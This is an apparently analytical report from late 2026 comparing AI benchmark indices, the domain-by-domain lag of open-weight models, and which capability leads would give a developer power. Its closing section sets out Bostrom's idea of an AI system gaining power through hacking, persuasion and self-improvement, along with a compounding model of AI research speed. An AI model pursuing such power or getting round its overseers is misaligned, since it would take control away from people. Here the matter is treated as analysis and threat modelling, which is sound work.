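In November 2026, four broad indices had three different leaders. Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the ECI and on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, where GPT-6.2 Astra came second and Gemini 4 Neon third. GPT-6.2 Astra led GDPx, the research firm SemiAnalysis's own benchmark, with 19.3%, compared with 16.4% for Fable 5.2 and 10.1% for Neon (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Neon led LiveBench 2.0 with 87.4%, while Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra tied at 84.9% (Faisal, 2026, *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic*).

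The LiveBench result is the least certain of these. Faisal took it from BenchLeader, a website that tracks benchmarks, rather than from LiveBench itself. The data are also dated 6 November, although Google released Neon on 18 November. The date may refer to the question set rather than the test runs.

| Index | Aim | What sets the weights | First in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Ability shared across many benchmarks | A statistical fit | Claude Fable 5.2 |
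| Intelligence Index | Real-world use of language models | Fixed percentages for nine tests | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| GDPx | The most valuable work for the best models | The choice of 206 tasks in 11 domains | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| LiveBench 2.0 | Practical work, with fresh questions | The choice of seven suites, five of them agentic | Gemini 4 Neon |

### What counts in each index

Epoch AI calculates the ECI's benchmark weights from models' scores instead of setting them by hand. It infers how hard each benchmark is from the models' overlapping results and gives the most informative benchmarks the most weight. This lets the ECI compare models that haven't been tested on the same benchmarks. Some of the scores come from developers, who may publish only their best ones, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards.

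This method favors all-rounders. Epoch AI cautions that highly specialized models may get low ECI scores even if they are very capable in their own domain. Suppose a model takes four benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. On one it performs like a model with an ECI of 170 and scores 98%. On the other three it performs like a model with an ECI of 140 and scores 12%. A simple least-squares fit with one capability value predicts the same score on all four benchmarks, and its error is smallest when that score is the average, 33.5%. That corresponds to an ECI of about 147, 23 points below the model's level in its specialty.

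The ECI also leaves out benchmarks that use chess-style ratings, because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. This excludes tests in which a judge compares finished pieces of work, and those are the tests on which Claude Opus 5.5 beat the larger Fable 5.2.

The Intelligence Index has fixed weights, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists in full. Version 5, from late October, has four categories worth 25% each:

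| Category | Test | What models do | Weight | Leader on 28 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Business workflows | 5% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source code | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs on the command line | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
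| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks on the command line | 15% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Difficult factual questions | 15% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| | HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 10% | Gemini 4 Carbon |

None of the nine tests is dedicated to mathematics, so OpenAI gets no direct credit for the domain where its record is strongest. AA-Omniscience gives a 5% weight to avoiding wrong guesses, which helps Google because its models are far better at this than their rivals.

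LiveBench 2.0, which the company Abacus AI runs, mainly tests agents. Five of its suites cover long agentic tasks, coding, browser use, research and design, and two shorter ones cover reasoning and data analysis. Abacus AI changes the questions with every release so that models can't have seen them in training. Faisal reports that Neon came first in browser use, with 95.6%, and tied with Fable 5.2 in research, with 94.5%. No suite is devoted to mathematics or factual reliability, so OpenAI's best domain and Google's caution about facts count for little in the index.

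Most of these indices give little weight to multimodal skill. The Intelligence Index mainly tests English text, and Artificial Analysis measures image, speech and multilingual skills separately. The index's closest thing to a visual test is GDP.pdf, which has a weight of 5% and includes documents with charts. GDPx has no multimodal domain and LiveBench has no multimodal suite, though LiveBench's browser use and design tasks may require reading some images. The ECI uses image and video tests, but doesn't penalize a model for having no scores on them. Gemini 4 Carbon accepts video and speech, unlike Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, but this adds nothing to its Intelligence Index score.

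### Gemini 4 Carbon's one-point lead

Gemini 4 Carbon reached the top of the Intelligence Index on 28 October, when only selected users had access to it. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave it 59 points, one more than Opus 5.5. Carbon led only four of the nine tests, but those four carry 45% of the weight. It led neither of the coding tests and was well behind on the most heavily weighted test of office work.

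A poor result in office work lowers a model's total surprisingly little. Carbon had a rating of 1,609 on AA-Briefcase and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 1,812. On the usual scale, that gap means Carbon would lose about three in four head-to-head comparisons with Sonnet. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from these ratings and divides by 2,000 to combine them with percentages. The gap of 203 therefore becomes 0.10, and at a weight of 15% it takes only 1.5 points off Carbon's total. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that reduction.

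Carbon was more cautious about facts than Opus 5.5, with a wrong-guess rate 39 percentage points lower. At a weight of 5%, that difference adds about 2 points to Carbon's total relative to Opus, which is more than Carbon's whole lead.

Opus probably answered more questions correctly than Carbon, which got 58% right. The published scores imply about 65% for Opus, because the test's overall score is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Penalizing wrong guesses is reasonable, since a confident error can do more damage than admitting ignorance, but the penalty determined which model led the index. If Artificial Analysis had given the whole 15% to accuracy, Opus would have led by about 1.3 points.

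Coding was a smaller weakness for Carbon than it appears in the table. Carbon scored 59 on the separate Coding Agent Index, compared with 62 for Opus 5.5, and came second on two of the component tests. This is a big improvement for Google, whose models had usually been weak at coding.

### What happens when an index changes

Revisions to an index can show how the choice of tests affects the ranking, because the tests change while the models stay the same. In OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 led Astra by 68.1 to 67.0 on version 1.4 of the Coding Agent Index. On 9 September, after the index was revised, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Astra ahead by 62 to 60.

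Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes September changes to all three parts of the index. Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced version 2.1, with 66 harder tasks and different limits on time and computing power. DeepSWE kept its 113 tasks but got new software environments and more isolated code checking. The third part, a set of questions about code repositories, switched to the grading method of its creator, Scale AI.

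Astra scored 59.1% on the new Terminal-Bench and Opus 5 scored 49.0% in Artificial Analysis's tests for the Intelligence Index. Each part makes up a third of the coding index, so this lead adds about 3 points to the gap in their totals, roughly the whole swing between the two models. The actual effect of switching versions also depends on how far apart the models were on the old one, and because three things changed at once, nobody can work out the exact effect of each from the totals.

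Astra also gained ground on the Intelligence Index in early September. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2, which dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models scored close to the maximum, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Fable 5.1 ranked first and Astra second. A few days later, version 4.3 added Terminal-Bench 4.0 and replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA. These two tests carried only 15% of the weight, but Astra beat Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench and ranked first on AutomationBench-AA. The two models were now tied at 53 on the index.

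The move to version 5 had a larger effect. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Google's new model level with Astra at 53. Four weeks later, version 5 gave Argon 50 and Astra 57 at the same effort settings. Tests kept from the previous version made up only 35% of version 5's weight.

Several of the changes suited Astra. Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA, on which Astra had done worse than its own predecessor. Science rose from 20% to 25% of the index, and Astra was first on both tests in the new science category when version 5 launched. These changes are not a sign of bias, because Artificial Analysis had been planning the new version for months before Argon came out. Its stated aims were harder, more realistic tests and more private questions that developers can't train on.

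On 6 October, Vals AI scored Argon at 68.9% and Astra at 63.1% on its own index of tasks in areas such as finance and software. Within a month, Argon had been about 6 points ahead of Astra, level with it and 7 points behind it, depending on the index and its version.

Harder tests can also widen the gap between models without changing their order. The CritPt score in version 5 covers 40 physics questions, because Artificial Analysis left out 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 72% to 61% on the remaining 40. If both models solved all 30 omitted questions, they would score 84% and 78% on the full 70, and the lead would shrink from 11 points to about 6.

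This is one likely reason why the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12 in version 5. Another is that the share of the index using private questions or answers rose from 45% to 60%. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks, which would make them look better than they are. The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its developer, Moonshot, had not yet released the weights. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind the leader.

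Some revisions have smaller effects. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its grading models with a more capable one. Most scores changed by less than a point and the same models stayed at the top, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the gap that separated Carbon from Opus 5.5.

### Choosing domains by economic value

An index could also cover only the work that matters most, instead of weighting every kind of work equally. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) predicts that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from sectors where the most capable models easily earn back their cost, rather than evenly from across the economy. It concludes that benchmarks based on each industry's share of GDP, or on official lists of occupations, measure progress in the wrong places.

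The GDPx benchmark covers chip design, hardware design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, materials science, software engineering, alignment and recursive self-improvement (using AI to improve AI). It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. SemiAnalysis built the tasks with 14 specialist companies and made them very hard. When it came out at the start of November, Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score, 12%.

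The leading model varied a lot by domain. Opus 5.5 led in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design. GPT-6 Astra led clearly in recursive self-improvement and also in materials science, while Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology and narrowly in software engineering. Meta's Muse Wonder Full was the best available model for cybersecurity by a meaningful margin. Almost every model scored zero in finance and law. Models from the same family sometimes had very similar strengths and weaknesses, which suggests that an uneven profile can be characteristic of a developer, not just of a single model.

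The economic argument is right that many jobs don't need the strongest model, and that an index full of such jobs can't show much about progress at the frontier. Kan and colleagues acknowledge that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. A company choosing a model for those tasks should therefore give GDPx little weight, even if the index tracks the frontier well.

The choice of domains is harder to defend as a measure of economic value. It rests on a forecast of where revenue will appear, and other analysts could reasonably disagree with that forecast. Alignment research generates little revenue itself, so it must be on the list because it is important in some other way. Several domains are also closely related. Chip design and hardware design are listed separately, for example, so Opus 5.5 got two wins where another index might have counted one.

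Nearly every model available in early November scored zero in finance and law, so these domains, though valuable, had almost no influence on the GDPx ranking. In practice, GDPx compared those models on nine domains.

Kan and colleagues were pleased that the launch ranking matched their own impressions of the models, but this is weak support for the ranking because they also chose the domains. The domain results also sometimes conflict with other tests. Carbon led software engineering on GDPx, while Opus 5.5 led both FrontierCode 2.0 and the Coding Agent Index in the same few days. Two indices can therefore disagree about who leads a domain, regardless of how much weight they give it.

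Refusals affect the ranking too. OpenAI and Anthropic use safety classifiers, automatic filters that block some requests in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. A blocked task lowers a model's score even if the model could have done it. Kan and colleagues think weaker filters probably explain Carbon's win in biology, and Neon's win there later in the month.

They therefore published a second ranking in late November that leaves out the three affected domains and gives partial credit in finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra was first in both versions, so refusals don't explain its lead. Kan and colleagues consider it bad at software engineering, which makes it another overall leader with a marked weakness. The first version is more useful to a biologist who needs a task done, since a model that refuses the task can't help. The second is better for a government that wants to know what a developer's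 technology can do, because it avoids treating refusals as inability.

The size of the lead is less certain. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 2.9 percentage points, or about six of the 206 tasks if every task counts equally. Each domain has about 19 tasks on average, so one task can move a domain score by around 5 points.

### What a fair comparison would publish

The most important thing to publish is each model's capability profile, meaning its score on every test. Artificial Analysis does this, and its guide to the Coding Agent Index advises reading the total alongside the separate results, because a model can be good at understanding code but less reliable at changing it. The profile should also cover important domains that the index leaves out, such as multimodal work, even if those scores don't count toward the total.

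An index should publish its weights next to its ranking, along with the smallest change in weights that would alter the order, so that readers can tell when not to make much of it. In the version 5 launch figures, Opus 5.5 led Astra by 58 to 57. Opus was 4 points ahead on FrontierCode, a coding test, and Astra, at its best setting, was 11 points ahead on CritPt, a physics test. Moving about 7 percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to CritPt would have produced a tie.

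Cost and effort settings can matter as much as a model's weights. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort, for about $10 per task, but only 35 at low effort, for $0.98. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27, which is three points below Opus 5.5's top score but puts it 20 points ahead for a buyer with about a dollar to spend on each task.

Indices should report refusals separately. The Coding Agent Index scores a task as zero if the model or its developer blocks it on safety grounds, and Artificial Analysis reports how often this happens. If it happens on 2% of attempts, refusals can't have lowered the model's score by more than 2 points. Indices should also give a date and version number for every score. Raschka warns that a difference between scores from two versions reflects changes in the tests as well as changes in the models.

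A fair comparison would also report whether any developer dominates. At the end of October, no developer dominated the nine tests of the Intelligence Index. Google led four, Anthropic two, and OpenAI, Moonshot and Meta one each. Anthropic's two leads came from different models, Opus 5.5 in coding and Sonnet 5.5 in office work, and an index that ranks single models can't show that one developer holds both.

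Dominance needs a margin for error, because otherwise almost any model can avoid being dominated by leading narrowly on one test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader overall on 27 October, but no rival dominated it, because it was first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had scored 64% a month earlier, a difference of about two of the test's 66 tasks. It would be better to count a domain lead only when it is larger than chance could easily produce, and to list the undominated models as an unranked group.

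## Does the size of a lead depend on the domain?

A follower can be ahead of its rivals in one domain and half a year behind them in another. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, because several testers have measured how far these trail *closed* models, whose developers keep the weights private. Most of the strongest open-weight models in 2026 came from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, but open-weight models and Chinese models are not the same group. Amazon, a US company, released an open-weight model, Ergo, in December, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was available only through Moonshot's own services for its first 12 days.

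### One model, three very different gaps

Moonshot introduced an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 16 July. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that people see and use. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* (The Decoder) gives ratings, based on people's preferences, of 1,679 for K3, 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for Sol. On the usual chess-style scale, K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 means winning about 57% of direct comparisons.

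K3 did far worse at difficult mathematics. It scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where Fable 5 had scored 88% in June. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in April, had scored about 75%, so K3 was at least two and a half months behind in this domain, and probably further.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most cyber-capable US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the best closed models.

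The gap was wider in exploit development, where a model must turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did so on none.

These results all come from the same model at about the same time, so release dates can't explain why K3 led one test and trailed badly on others. The kind of test may explain part of the difference, since voters can prefer a web page for its looks, while an exploit is judged only on whether it works.

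### DeepSeek V4 Pro across five domains

CAISI ran a broader comparison in April, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five domains with controlled budgets and software setups. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
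| | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |

DeepSeek's model had already passed Opus 4.6, then about two months old, in mathematics and roughly matched it in science. But it was well behind in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, and on PortBench, which tests moving software from one programming language to another. The cybersecurity score is the least certain because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

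GPT-5.5 was already at or near the maximum on all three mathematics contests, so the near-tie with it is weak evidence of equal ability on harder problems. K3's 39% on FrontierMath a few months later suggests that harder problems would have shown a larger gap, although K3 is another company's model. The evidence supports the claim that Chinese models have caught up in contest mathematics, but not in mathematics as a whole.

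CAISI combined the results into a single estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Its formula works like the ECI's but uses the same slope for all tasks, so it assumes that GPT-5.5's odds of success are higher than DeepSeek's by the same factor on every task. Judging by the average scores in the table, that factor was about 5 on the cybersecurity test and 1.3 on FrontierScience. The eight-month estimate therefore summarizes very different gaps, and it is affected by CAISI's decision to weight the five domains equally.

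An older CAISI evaluation found a similar pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, a hacking test, Kimi scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

### How many months behind in cybersecurity?

In October, Epoch AI used its Cyber ECI to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and two April models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, had scored 162 and 165. GLM-5.3 therefore roughly matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. By October that frontier was at 171.

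Some of these scores are based on only a few tests, but the estimated lag in months is fairly reliable. The closed models that scored from 157 to 165 all came out in March and April, so GLM-5.3's true level could be a few points higher without changing the lag much.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The four-to-seven-month range comes mainly from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, including Opus 4.6. On long simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

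DeepSeek V4 Pro was even more uneven. It matched a five-month-old model on the short tasks, but on the 32-step network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It is also unclear whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. If it can't keep the plan going, part of the "cyber" lag is a lag in agentic work.

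The latest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). The two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, and neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 dates from June, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while open-weight models had become more skilled.

### The overall lag is shorter

Epoch AI's overall figure is the fairest comparison for its cyber estimate of six to seven months, because both use versions of the same index. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind on the general ECI since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, while GLM-5.3 was 11 points behind on the Cyber ECI. The gaps in months are more comparable than the gaps in points because Epoch AI scales each index separately. But the four-month figure is an average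 over part of a year, and the cyber estimate is a snapshot from October.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag can be compared across two measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is meant to track models on one continuous scale even as tests change. Kimi scored 337, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The first public closed model to reach Kimi's level was Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days before the article's publication on 3 December. In AISI's cyber tests, Kimi matched a model from June, five to six months earlier.

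The size of a lag also depends on the date used to measure it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind when Moonshot launched it on 23 October, 64 days behind when the company released the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. An open-weight lag grows every day until a better open-weight model comes out, even if no new rival appears.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Counted from | Lag |
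|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Release of the weights | 64 days |
| Progress Index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December | 93 days |
| General ECI (Epoch AI) | Best available | Average since January | 4 months |
| Five domains (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | 8 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | The model's release | 4 months |
| Long cyberattacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | The model's release | Nearly 7 months |
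| Cyber ECI (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | October | 6–7 months |
| New simulated networks (AISI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Early December | 5–6 months |

Many of the differences in this table have nothing to do with domains. AISI's July figures and Epoch AI's October figure for the cyber gap are based on different models, tests and starting dates, so they don't show that the gap grew over the summer. CAISI's eight months and Raschka's 93 days are both overall estimates, but they are for different companies' models, about seven months apart, with different mixes of tests.

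The difference between cybersecurity and overall capability is more likely to be real. It appears both in Epoch AI's two indices and in the results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and in each case the lag is two to three months longer in cybersecurity. The Kimi comparison is imperfect because Raschka counted only models that the public could use, while AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, and because three simulated networks are a small sample.

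Open-weight and Chinese developers need separate estimates. The best American open-weight model on the Progress Index, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the frontier, which put it about three months behind the best Chinese open-weight model.

### Office work

Kimi K3.1 Pro is unusually strong at office work. In late October, Artificial Analysis rated it 1,678 on AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder (1,659), Grok 4.7 (1,638) and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (1,609). Carbon was first on the overall Intelligence Index that week, yet Kimi's rating implies that it would win about 60% of comparisons with Carbon on this test. Kimi would still lose about two in three comparisons with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which leads the test.

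In July, the earlier Kimi K3 averaged 56 minutes per task on these projects, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A company that needs the work quickly might therefore see a larger gap than the ratings show.

Open-weight models looked much worse in Epoch AI's trial on its own office work. They struggled even with the well-defined tasks that the leading closed models handled best. The trial almost certainly did not include Kimi K3.1 Pro, since Mantell and Stewart summarized the results on the day Moonshot introduced it.

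The two tests also use different standards. Ratings on AA-Briefcase are relative, so the best of several inadequate reports still gets a high rating. Epoch AI applied the standard it uses for its own employees, and no model met it reliably. Kimi's high rating is good evidence that it had caught up with several closed rivals on one kind of office project, but not that it can do an office job.

### Safeguards and deliberate restrictions

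Blocked requests, which lowered some models' scores on GDPx, can also hide a closed model's lead in cybersecurity. Suppose a closed model can solve 80% of a set of security tasks, but its filters block a quarter of the tasks, and these are no easier or harder than the rest. Its public version will score 60%, the same as an open-weight model that can solve only 60% of the tasks but has no filters.

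For this reason, UK AISI and CAISI turned off the US models' system-level safeguards when they compared them with Kimi K3, so their results show the gap in what the models can do. A member of the public would find a smaller gap, or none, because the public versions of the US models have their safeguards on, while K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits.

Part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag in cyber capabilities may be deliberate. Moonshot said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the lag this explains without a score for the unrestricted version.

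Whatever Moonshot changed, the model still didn't refuse any of the attack tasks in AISI's December tests, even though AISI tested it as released (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). One of the simulated networks had real-time antivirus on every machine and no weak login methods.

Safeguards might create real capability gaps as well as misleading ones. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at exploits could come from *distillation*, training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's public answers would get few examples of this skill and many of ordinary coding. This explanation fits K3's profile in July, but it is a guess about how Moonshot trained the model.

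Moonshot has other ways to improve its models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. If this kind of training also teaches hacking, filters on American models will only slow a follower down.

### Tuning to popular tests

A trailing model can look closer to the frontier than it is if its developer trains for well-known benchmarks or publishes only its best results. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as models released two months earlier. CAISI found that its capabilities were closer to those of GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests weren't public.

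In software engineering, DeepSeek was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 34 points behind on the private PortBench. Much of the wider gap is probably due to PortBench being better at separating strong models from weaker ones, whoever made them, rather than to DeepSeek being tuned for the public test. OpenAI's own small model, GPT-5.4 mini, showed nearly the same pattern, scoring 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one, and DeepSeek was slightly ahead of it on both.

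Kimi K3.1 Pro's coding scores are similarly hard to interpret. It took first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, but scored only 25.5% on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored about the same on FrontierCode, at 25.7%. FrontierCode is also unusually strict. Its 132 tasks require changes that a project's maintainers would accept, and failing any essential check means a score of zero, so it tests a somewhat different skill from writing code that works.

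Open-weight models don't always do worse on private questions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, ahead of Argon, although it was 18 points behind Argon on the overall Intelligence Index. A better check for tuning would give each model public and private questions of the same type and difficulty. If a follower's score dropped much more than the leader's on the private questions, tuning would be the likely reason.

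Kimi K3.1 Pro's overall score also depended on the index version. It had 55 points on version 4.3.2, as Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* shows, and 46 on version 5, which has more private tests. In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on that index while also reporting the 93-day lag. Both can be true because a gap in points doesn't correspond to a fixed number of days. If a new closed model is a large improvement, a follower can be many points behind it but only a short time behind the previous leader.

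### What "three months behind" means

Raschka's 93-day figure indicates only that, on one index, the best open-weight model in early December was about as capable overall as the best closed model available to the public at the start of September. A buyer with varied needs can use that as a rough guide to what an open-weight model offers.

Moonshot's three-month lag is an average, so it may have been further behind in some domains than in others. A company level with the leader in three domains and a year behind in a fourth would also average three months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, and estimating a cyber lag from an overall lag is just as unreliable.

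A follower that is three months behind won't necessarily catch up in three months, because if both companies improve at the same pace, it will still be three months behind a year later. The next lag is also hard to predict from past ones. In Raschka's data, the lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag between the companies' best systems could be longer or shorter than 93 days.

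A model that is behind can also be dangerous. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on the Cyber ECI, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that it turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release.

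## Which domain leads would give a developer the most power?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that would give an AI system power over the rest of the world: strategy, persuasion, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. Bostrom was writing about a very capable AI acting for itself, but the same abilities would also give power to a company, as long as it keeps control of its models.

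Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead so large that its holder could take control of the world. That takes far more than having the best model or the most customers. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it still couldn't dictate to the Soviet Union. A developer could fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage and still have a lot of power, for example over prices or over governments that depend on its models.

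A lead brings more power if it compounds (helps its owner get further ahead), if rivals can't easily copy it, and if the owner can use it to control what other people do. This is a rough assessment of the six abilities:

| Ability | Does a lead compound? | Can rivals copy it? | Does it give control over others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Yes, directly | Partly | Only through the other abilities |
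| Strategy | Slowly, through better decisions | With difficulty | Yes, if people with resources follow the advice |
| Persuasion | Slowly, through money and allies | Yes, once similar models are public | Yes, unless people learn to resist it |
| Hacking | Only if it yields useful secrets | Yes, within months | Yes, until defenders fix the flaws |
| Technology research | Yes, but slowly | Yes, but slowly | Yes, especially through weapons |
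| Economic productivity | Yes, because profits buy chips | Yes, but slowly | Through money and dependence |

A lead in hacking could quickly turn into control, because a company that could break into any system could read its rivals' secrets or shut down a power grid. But defenders can fix a flaw once they know about it, so much of this power can be used only once. The current lead is also small. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had the same Cyber ECI score in October, and the best open-weight model was about half a year behind.

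OpenAI's strength in mathematics belongs under technology research. A published proof brings its discoverer fame but little power, since everyone can use it. New weapons, drugs or materials would bring more power, but they require laboratory work, manufacturing and testing, which a better model can't always speed up.

A lead in economic productivity compounds because a developer whose agents do more paid work can buy more chips. Anthropic's lead on freelance projects therefore has some strategic value. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 article for Epoch AI that most of AI's economic value would come from automating work broadly rather than from automating research. If they are right, a lead in ordinary office work is worth more money than a lead in science. But this route to power is slow, and governments can tax, regulate or break up a rich company along the way.

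None of the broad indices compared earlier tests strategy or persuasion separately, so a developer could be well ahead in these two of Bostrom's six abilities without those rankings showing it.

Bostrom singled out self-improvement because a system that can improve itself can acquire the other five abilities, though self-improvement alone gives no control over anyone.

### The compounding argument

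The argument that AI research automation matters most has four premises:

1. AI makes AI research faster.
2. The developer whose AI does this keeps most of the gain.
3. Faster research widens that developer's lead.
4. A lead in AI research turns into leads in other domains.

Suppose two companies start level, and AI lets one do research at 1.5 times the old speed and the other at 1.2 times. After a year, the first has made progress that would have taken 18 months at the old speed, and the second has made 14.4 months' worth, so the first is 3.6 months ahead. The second, still working at 1.2 times the old speed, would need three more calendar months to reach the point the first has reached.

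Nothing compounds in this example, because the speeds stay fixed. To add compounding, suppose that research speed rises with progress:

speed = 1 + 0.05 × months of progress so far

Both companies follow this rule, but one starts three months before the other. Progress is again in months at the old speed:

| Time since the follower started | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap in progress | Follower's delay |
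|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 | 3 months |
| 1 year | 22.3 | 16.4 | 5.9 | 3 months |
| 2 years | 57.1 | 46.4 | 10.7 | 3 months |

The gap in progress more than triples in two years, but the delay stays the same because both companies are on the same path and one started earlier. Compounding alone makes each month of delay correspond to a larger gap in progress, but it doesn't put a follower further behind in time.

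This is why Bostrom thought so much depended on speed. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few days, a company three months ahead would probably finish before any rival began. If the same change took decades, several companies would go through it at the same time, and a three-month lead would hardly matter.

The delay itself grows only if the leader improves faster than its rivals, perhaps because it has more computing power or methods they don't know about.

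### How much does AI speed up research?

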